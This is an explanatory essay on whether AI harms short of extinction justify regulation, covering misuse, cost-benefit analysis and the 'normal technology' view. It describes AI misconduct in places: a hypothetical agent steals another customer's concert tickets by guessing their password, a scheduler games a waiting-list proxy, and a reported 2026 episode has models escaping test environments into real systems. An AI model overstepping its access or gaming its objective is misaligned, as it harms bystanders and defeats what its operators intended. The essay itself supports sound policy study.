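# Why AI harms short of extinction can justify regulation: misuse, and systems that pursue goals too literally

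## Misuse, over-literal systems and the scale of harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws and public rules that govern how people build, sell and use AI systems, such as chatbots, image generators, and software that ranks job applicants or picks the next video on a social network. It became widely disputed in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and much of the dispute has concerned one possible reason to regulate, that AI might wipe out humanity. A more modest thesis is that harm short of extinction can be sufficient reason to regulate.

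"Sufficient" means that a government need not settle whether AI could kill everyone before it regulates. "Can be" is weaker than "is" because the justification depends on how large and how likely the harm is, whether AI adds anything to it, whether courts and existing laws already deal with it, and what burdens the proposed rule would impose. The thesis does not depend on how likely extinction is, so someone who puts that risk at zero and someone who puts it at one in ten can both accept it. It also does not justify every rule, because even a serious harm does not justify a rule that fails to reduce it.

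### From one victim to extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The second category includes futures in which people survive with no prospect of recovery. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of a permanent dystopian society. Even a disaster with an enormous death toll may not qualify, because humanity could recover from it. The Black Death killed as many as 200 million people, by the estimate used in that paper, and COVID-19 killed millions. Humanity recovered from both, so they count as harm short of extinction.

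AI harms short of extinction vary widely in scale. The smallest affect one person at a time. Scientific American lists wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography (fabricated sexual images of real people) among the existing dangers of AI tools on the market. A single false match by a face-recognition system can lead to an innocent person being jailed.

One careless deployment can harm thousands of people. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, describe how the Dutch tax authority, relying on risk profiles that AI systems had helped to create, wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded that they repay large sums. This pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty.

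The closest precedent for a loss in the billions of dollars is NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017. It spread to shipping and drug companies around the world, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. For a mass-casualty event, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Tokyo subway attack of March 1995, in which members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on several trains, killing 13 people and injuring about 5,800. The attack was terrible but fell far short of the cult's aim of bringing about the end of the world, which shows that an attacker's ambition is a poor guide to the scale of the harm.

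Neither NotPetya nor the Tokyo attack involved AI. They are reference points for how much harm the upper steps involve. Whether AI makes events of that size more likely is an empirical question.

### Who intends the harm

Two kinds of AI harm matter most for the thesis, and what separates them is whether anybody means the harm to happen.

In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to harm others. For example, a man might feed a speech generator a young woman's voice from a video she posted, then phone her grandmother in that voice and ask for bail money. The software works as its makers designed it, but the man uses it to steal the grandmother's savings.

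An over-literal system does what its objective or instruction rewards rather than what its makers or users meant, causing harm that nobody intended. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Suppose a clinic tells a scheduling system to shorten its waiting list, and the system removes every patient who doesn't answer a text message within an hour. The list gets shorter, but nobody sees a doctor any sooner. The clinic used the length of the list as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it wanted, and the system improved the proxy in a way that harmed patients.

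Brauner and Chan cite a real case close to this, in which a health system meant to allocate care by need used past spending as a proxy. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, the system discriminated against them, although its makers had not intended it to.

The practice of separating malicious use from other causes of AI harm goes back at least to 2023, when Hendrycks and colleagues sorted catastrophic AI risks by cause. Malicious use was the intentional cause, separate from competitive races between companies or states, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AIs", systems that escape human control. Their scheme is a useful precedent, but its categories differ from the ones above in two ways. They reserved "malicious use" for large-scale devastation, whereas misuse as defined here includes harm to one person, such as the grandmother. They also put "proxy gaming",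 their name for the extreme pursuit of a flawed objective, under rogue AIs, alongside deception and power-seeking, in a chapter about controlling agents far more intelligent than people. The clinic's scheduler needs no such intelligence, because even a crude formula can pursue a bad proxy.

AI races and organisational accidents are better understood as conditions that make both kinds of harm more likely. A company in a hurry may release a model that helps criminals, or an agent that nobody has tested properly. Some AI harms, such as those caused by plain error, fall outside both kinds.

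Some cases are borderline. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or code, to complete a task. A user might tell an agent to get her two seats for a sold-out concert, whatever it takes, and not to come back with questions. The agent then guesses another customer's password and transfers that customer's tickets. The user didn't want a theft, but she gave a capable tool an instruction without limits, and a court might well call that reckless, meaning that she knowingly took an unjustified risk. This is over-literal pursuit under the test of intent, though the user bears a good share of the fault. It would be misuse if she had foreseen the password-guessing and welcomed it.

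Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) group together people who use AI "negligently, recklessly, or maliciously" and argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help is a likelier and earlier danger than a rogue machine. That grouping makes sense for deciding whom to blame, but separating malicious use from over-literal systems is more useful for choosing a remedy. A filter that screens requests for malice would let the concert-goer's request through, because it wasn't malicious. A rule against agents using other people's passwords would have prevented the theft, but it wouldn't have hindered the man with the cloned voice.

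### What "regulation" covers

Regulation can mean anything from a few hours of paperwork to outright prohibition. At the light end, disclosure rules require a company to tell users or the public something, for instance that the voice on the phone is a machine. Incident reporting rules require it to notify an authority when a system has caused harm or come close. Safety standards go further and prescribe tests or design features. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) discusses compulsory red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what dangerous behaviour or information they can get from it.

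Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, instead lets the company choose its own precautions and makes it bear the cost of choosing badly. Under licensing, a company may not build or release a system until an authority has approved it. Tokson and colleagues raise a similar possibility, government prescreening of models. Under a ban, the company may not build or release the system at all.

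The European Union's AI Act combines several of these tools. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the version that the European Parliament had passed at the time. That version sorted uses of AI by risk, banning some, such as social scoring, placing others under official oversight, and treating the rest more lightly. The paper also notes that the Act's proponents had suggested that discrimination was a greater threat than extinction. At least one very large AI law is therefore already based, in good part, on harms short of extinction.

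A given harm may justify one of these tools and not another. Voice-cloning fraud is a fair argument for disclosure or liability, but a poor one for licensing every speech generator, including those that people who have lost their voices to illness rely on. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen is an argument for rules that apply before any harm occurs, since a duty to pay damages is not much use after an epidemic. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly proposed restricting access to the most dangerous models as well as holding developers liable. Arguments about AI regulation often fail to separate mild measures from drastic ones. Even if fraud warrants incident reporting, it may not warrant a halt to AI development, and a critic who shows that a halt would be ruinous has not answered the case for incident reporting.

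### How extinction came to dominate the debate

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

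The one-sentence statement mentioned only extinction, but its organisers also acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). They explained that the short text was meant to make the most severe risks easier to talk about. In the press release, Hendrycks named malicious use and misinformation as immediate problems.

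Some critics thought the statement drew attention away from harm that AI companies were already doing. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who that same day accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. *Nature*'s editors, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, complained in June that doomsday talk spurs nations to compete over AI and lets company executives dominate the discussion of its risks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, worried instead that the alarm would cast doubt on American technology. Its *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023) contrasted viruses and atomic bombs, whose horrors are "all too real", with AI risks that were still vague.

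Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the statement and collect signatures, answered the charge of distraction by arguing that present and future harms have common roots, including weak accountability and the difficulty of building systems that behave as intended. Tokson and colleagues called the choice between present and future harms a false one. Much of this exchange was about which harm deserves the most attention. But legislators routinely decide whether a harm is bad enough to justify a rule without ranking it against others. For example, they set standards for car brakes without first deciding whether crashes are worse than cancer.

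By the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, policymakers had moved away from the subject of extinction, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Then in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that some of their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One incident involved Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

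On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people want of them), publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. He feared future systems, particularly ones that improve themselves. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported that he considered today's models low risk. It also reported that Coxon thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

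More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post within days. A similar resignation message from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg thinks public anger over data centres had made people more receptive to the warning, and points out that a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore poor evidence for or against his claim. Axios also reported the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite rules that favour them, but this is poor evidence against his claim too.

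The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that tracks AI incidents, classed the episode in its *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) as a "hazard" because harm was plausible but had not yet occurred. Extinction can only ever be classed as a hazard, since nobody would be left to report it afterwards. Wrongful arrests and the Dutch fraud accusations have already happened, so a legislator can count the victims without trusting anyone's forecast. This advantage shrinks as the harms become more severe, because a mass-casualty attack with AI's help is also, so far, only a prediction.

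Some people unmoved by Coxon's warning still wanted governments to act. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. This is a hopeful guess, which he offers as a journalist's opinion, but his support for political action on AI safety does not depend on it. He is more afraid of people using AI "to kill and harm one another", and he sees "tremendous value" in domestic and international efforts to deal with the risks.

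## The view that serious harm to others is reason enough

People who hold this view think of AI as one more technology that can injure bystanders. A government may restrict it, they argue, for the same reasons that justify brake standards and drug trials. The risk of extinction, if there is one, would strengthen a case that is already complete. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments are right to regulate cars, drugs, aircraft and chemicals to prevent harms far smaller than extinction, and harms of similar size deserve similar treatment when AI causes them.
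2. AI causes harms of that size, or creates a real risk of them.
3. The people who profit from AI do not bear the full cost of those harms.
4. At least one available rule would prevent more harm than it causes.

If all of this is true, a government is justified in adopting that rule.

The opening premise is mainly moral. Governments already regulate cars and drugs, but whether they should is a value judgement. So is the claim that a death matters equally whether a pill or software caused it. How much harm AI does, who suffers it and what a rule would achieve are empirical questions, and evidence on any of them could weaken the argument. Judging a rule also requires values, because a rule that prevents fraud might delay a useful medical tool, and somebody has to decide how much each matters.

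In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that a state may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. He added that such harm does not always justify coercion, so the argument also needs a premise about the rule's effects.

A stricter moral standard could block this argument. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a liberal state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". The law professor Tokson replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a great many existing laws. But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about forecasts of extinction. Their standard would be much easier for a rule against voice-cloning fraud to meet, because few reasonable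 people doubt that such fraud happens.

Economists call a cost to people outside a transaction an externality. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, sees "huge externalities" in what AI companies do. The minister Andrew Leigh, in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), suggests that these arise partly because developers earn money from more capable systems, while much of the benefit of safety work goes to others, including rivals.

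### Rules that followed smaller disasters

American drug law shows that a disaster can lead to strict rules even if it kills relatively few people. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

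In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two years later, after further collisions, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration and put it in charge of the country's airspace. The drug disaster and the Grand Canyon collision each killed fewer than 150 people, and Congress regulated drugs and aircraft without needing to believe that either could end humanity.

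These cases support the moral premise well, but they are a less certain guide to AI policy, because in both, investigators knew what had gone wrong and Congress could choose a remedy to match. A simple toxicity test, for example, would have shown that the solvent was poisonous. Someone who proposes an AI rule should be able to name the failure it would have prevented. Drugs and aircraft also have fairly narrow uses, so a regulator can check a pill against the disease it is supposed to treat. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of uses to check.

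Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, nevertheless thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as an exception. She describes it as the latest in a line of technologies that includes aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. Engineers built up a science of safety for those earlier technologies by learning from failures. She and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical fix.

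Kasirzadeh would borrow from existing regulation, such as the monitoring of medicines for side effects after they go on sale and aviation's confidential database of near misses. She adds that people who never agree on the odds of extinction can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits.

### What a very large catastrophe would justify

Governments compare lives with money using the value of a statistical life. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) explains the calculation. If people will pay at most $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, then 100,000 such people would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is the value of small reductions in risk across many people, not of any particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since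 updated) gives $14.2 million for 2025.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this standard method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one of them is

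1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

That is about 1.85% a decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed 5 billion would kill more than half of them. An average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade is therefore about 1%. Shulman and Thornley point out that this is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident in the US, where about 41,000 people die on the roads each year.

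Their prevention programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that reduction would save 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range when they wrote, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Economists value future benefits less than present ones, and if the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

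About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even for a voter who cares nothing about the next generation. Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to be cautious. They consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that cut, a typical value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-point figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, across a huge number of worlds like ours, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Their conclusion is also about public spending. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the programme, and none of their AI proposals directly restricts a company. A restriction would have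 to pass the same test, based on its own costs and effect on risk.

Shulman and Thornley wanted to replace an argument that appeals to future generations. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Many people reject that premise. Shulman and Thornley's more interesting objection is that the argument "overshoots". If the loss is that large, almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worth making for a minuscule reduction in the risk. A government that reasoned this way might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies. It might also build isolated underground colonies whose residents could restart civilisation. To fund these projects, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks.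 Voters would throw such a government out, so the argument cannot guide policy in a democracy. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis limits such spending because it is based on what people are willing to pay to protect themselves.

This result is narrower than the thesis that harm short of extinction can justify regulation. It shows that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on future people. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion people is far worse than a fraud against one elderly person, so we cannot infer from it that small harms are enough.

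Jones reaches a larger figure by a similar route. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and that many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI at least that high. In his model, a person who cares only about their own life divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The best division satisfies

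s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With values that Jones considers low (η = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180), the right-hand side is 1.8%, which implies spending a little under 2% of GDP on safety.

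With Jones's baseline inputs, the best amount to spend in the full model is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with varied inputs, and the average was 8.1%. In a third of those runs, the best amount was zero, either because the risk was small or because spending did little to reduce it. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1%, with the other baseline inputs unchanged, also brings the best amount to zero. Whether smaller harms justify spending therefore depends on how effectively the money reduces risk. Jones's baseline assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk. A cheap rule that closes off one particular danger could reduce risk much more per dollar.

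### The same sum for smaller harms

Shulman and Thornley also apply the method to harms that fall short of billions of deaths. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to cut the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly chance is roughly 1%, and a cut of that size would reduce it by a fifth. Shulman and Thornley think their pandemic measures would achieve this for less than $32 billion. This version of the case relies on an observed frequency rather than a forecast of something that has never happened.

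For any harmful event, the calculation is

net benefit = reduction in probability × (deaths × value of a statistical life + damage) − cost.

As an invented example, suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an AI-related disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would kill 1,000 people and do $10 billion of damage. At $13 million a life, slightly below the current official figure, the deaths count for $13 billion, which brings the total loss to $23 billion. Cutting the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth $230 million a year, $30 million more than the rule costs. Modest changes to the inputs would reverse this result.

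| Invented case | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule as described | $230 million | $200 million | $30 million |
| Reduction half as large | $115 million | $200 million | −$85 million |
| $7 million a life | $170 million | $200 million | −$30 million |
| Reduction half as large, cheaper rule | $115 million | $20 million | $95 million |

A rule also cannot reduce the chance of a disaster below zero. The rule in this example breaks even when it cuts the yearly chance by about 0.87 percentage points. If the disaster would happen less often than about once in 115 years, the rule costs more than it saves even if it prevents every such disaster. So a terrible outcome is not enough by itself to justify an expensive rule, and people who warn of mass-casualty events need to say something about how likely they are.

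Harms that happen every day are easier to assess, because we can use the number of cases prevented in place of the change in probability. If a rule stopped 20,000 frauds a year with an average loss of $10,000 (invented numbers again), it would save $200 million a year even if it prevented no deaths. Small harms can add up to a case for regulation, but a regulator who looks only for disasters would miss them.

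Some harms are hard to express in money. Sunstein, a law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, describes a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million and could value its benefits at only $265 million to $396 million, but went ahead with it. Many of the people at risk were very young children, and in some cases the driver who hit the child would be a parent, whose lifelong anguish is not included in the standard value of a life.

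The harm from fabricated sexual images is also hard to express in dollars, because most of it is humiliation and fear. But Shulman and Thornley mention that the US Department of Justice estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape, and found that the figure justified its 2012 standards for prisons. An agency could do something similar for sexual deepfakes. If such harms are left without a dollar value, agencies could cite them to approve any rule whose measured costs exceed its measured benefits. Sunstein therefore wants agencies to say how large those harms would have to be to justify the rule.

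### When the probabilities are guesses

All of these calculations need a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for the worst AI harms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can support a probability with similar past events or a sound theory, but extinction from AI has neither, which leaves only the forecaster's judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among the forecasting experts was 0.38%.

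A good track record does not show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, answers that numerical forecasts allow people to track who predicts AI progress accurately. That is true for common events, but it does not solve the problem for very rare ones. Tokson suggests estimating the probability of each part of the extinction scenario and multiplying the results. There is evidence on how often AI has overtaken people at particular tasks, how often systems have departed from their makers' intentions, and what happened to species that humans displaced. These precedents are relevant,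 but careful people could still derive very different probabilities from them.

Shulman and Thornley's calculation is therefore sensitive to the estimate used for AI. Replacing Ord's 10% with the forecasting experts' 0.38% lowers the combined risk over the century from 17% to about 8%, nearly all of it from pandemics and nuclear war.

The objection is weaker for common harms such as fraud, because a regulator can estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers do for car accidents. Regulators can also learn from past mass-casualty attacks, but there is little history to show how much AI would add to the risk.

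When regulators don't know the probability of a harm, they can use break-even analysis. They work out a rule's cost and ask how large its benefits would have to be to match it. White House guidance to federal agencies has long recommended this. In Sunstein's example, an agency that cannot quantify the benefits of a $200 million rule may still be able to show that they come to at least $200 million, which is enough to go ahead. If it cannot set a lower limit on the benefits, it can compare the harm with others that already have a monetary value, or state which assumptions would make the rule worthwhile.

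On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their whole $400 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the decade's risk by about 1 in 1,600. The $10 billion for AI breaks even at about 1 in 65,000. If the forecasting experts are right and the risk is spread evenly over the decades, the AI money would need to remove only about a thirtieth of the decade's risk from AI to break even. Someone who thinks Ord's estimate is far too high can therefore still support that spending, but would find it much harder to support a measure that cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

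Break-even analysis works only when people know something about the range of possible costs and benefits. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule should go ahead even though nobody knows where in that range the benefits fall, because the lowest figure exceeds the cost. If both the costs and the benefits of a technology could be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, the method gives no answer. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, meaning that people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them. Sunstein thinks it is rare in regulation, but suggests that the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years may be an example.

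Some writers respond by appealing to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI. Their argument concerns extinction, and they regard existing laws on consumer safety and privacy as piecemeal. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, argues more narrowly that an analysis may be badly skewed if it leaves out catastrophes because nobody can put a number on them.

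The standard reply to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that regulating is risky too, not just doing nothing. A rule that slows down AI might delay a cure. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, called the strong principle "literally paralyzing" because it forbids every option, including inaction.

Tokson defends a more precise rule called maximin, under which a government chooses the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. He thinks this rule supports meaningful AI regulation now. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates its appeal with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

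Gardiner, following John Rawls, recommends maximin only when the odds are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about the gains lost by being cautious. Sunstein doubts that AI meets the last condition, because eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He also notes that defenders of maximin once applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that now look badly out of date.

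For harms short of extinction, maximin can give silly answers. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million, with no way of knowing the odds. Maximin implies a ban, even though the possible loss is tiny compared with the possible gain. He therefore proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the others, and how much a society loses by avoiding it. A society loses very little by requiring incident reporting or a safety test for powerful models, so even a poorly understood risk of a mass-casualty event may be reason enough to require them. Banning a widely useful system would sacrifice much more, so supporters of a ban would need better evidence that the danger is real and that the ban would reduce it.

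## The view that AI is an ordinary technology and needs few special rules

Someone can accept cost-benefit reasoning and still conclude that AI needs few rules of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor defend that conclusion most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They offer this view as a median forecast and attach no probabilities to it.

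### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, such as large language models, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A company can release a better model overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it for diagnosis has to find a suitable product, test it on its own patients, change how its staff work and satisfy regulators. Electricity followed this pattern. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too.

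If this view is right, governments have time to see which harms appear and write rules for those. Drastic measures against a superintelligence that never arrives would do damage, for instance by leaving a few companies in control of AI.

This forecast is about the economy, but an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). Their case on misuse therefore depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

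### Why they put the defences downstream

A model usually receives little information about the person making a request. Suppose someone asks for a persuasive email from a bank to its customers. The user may work in the bank's marketing department or may be planning to steal passwords, and the wording of the request could be the same in both cases. Refusing such requests would deny help to some thieves, but also to many honest users.

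Other defenders can see more. An email provider can tell that one unknown sender has written to 50,000 people, and a bank can spot an unusual transfer and hold it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most effort to go into defences such as email filters, network security and checks on purchases of dangerous biological materials. They don't object to training models to refuse harmful requests, which can deter casual offenders, but they don't expect it to stop determined ones.

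The argument works well for emails and less well for material that is harmful in any context, such as a fabricated sexual image of a real child. It also understates what an AI company can learn. The company sees a customer's whole history, so it can notice an account that requests thousands of bank emails, even if none of the requests looks suspicious on its own.

Agents are a harder case because they can cause harm without a malicious user. The agent that guessed a stranger's password to get concert tickets had plenty of context, and it took the harmful step itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on ordinary security practice, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires. They also expect companies to discover systems that pursue goals too literally in testing or in minor jobs, before trusting them with anything important.

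That is plausible when the failure is obvious. But a manager who watches only the length of a clinic's waiting list will think the scheduler is doing well. And when the victim is a stranger, such as the person who lost the tickets, neither the agent's maker nor its user has much financial reason to limit its access. A law requiring such limits would be a special rule for AI, though a modest one that fits their general approach.

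### Resilience and who pays for it

Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main example is the internet, which let malicious programs called worms spread from computer to computer and do billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, fixing flaws faster and paying outsiders to report new ones, all without governments restricting access to computers.

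Attackers also gained tools for finding software flaws. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Such tools have outperformed people for years and are free to download, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that they helped defenders more, because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was difficult, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites for a while, and think government help could plausibly have reduced the damage.

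For AI, people who hold this view want security testing and rewards for finding bugs extended to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Against biological attacks, they want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and trusted experts to look for gaps in the defences. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

The alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced by a few months at most, so restrictions delay the spread only briefly unless governments keep tightening them. A government might start by testing models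 and end up licensing every release, or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

They also point to American controls on encryption software, which included export restrictions and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This example is useful but selective, since they also mention that Americans accepted wider police surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

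Kapoor and Narayanan support some AI regulation, including transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for researchers who test models for safety. They think testing models before release could help if it gives defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on AI chips a modest intervention. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, their argument is against aggressive safety legislation, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and is compatible with laws on deepfakes and misinformation.

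They oppose "extraordinary" intervention, which they describe as a matter of degree. A measure is more extraordinary if it addresses harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An audit requirement that a legislature passes after public debate would be much less extraordinary than an emergency order to withhold a model.

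Resilience also costs money. Kapoor and Narayanan's approach imposes none of this cost on AI companies, which they count as an advantage, so hospitals, taxpayers and DNA manufacturers pay instead. If a hospital has to spend more on security because of AI and the AI company contributes nothing, the hospital's extra spending is an externality. Some of these defences also need legal force. A DNA manufacturer that screens its orders pays for screening while a careless rival doesn't, so a law may be the only way to make all manufacturers screen.

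They accept that resilience requires legislation and public money, and that the federal government has provided little of either. This is the weakest part of their proposal, because it relies on the government to do many ordinary things well, and they say themselves that it often can't. Restricting models would also take a competent government, but it would involve far fewer organisations.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

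A rule about uses applies to whoever uses AI for a particular purpose. It might require a hospital to check triage software on its own patients. A rule about models applies to the developer, whatever customers do later, and might require tests for dangerous abilities before release.

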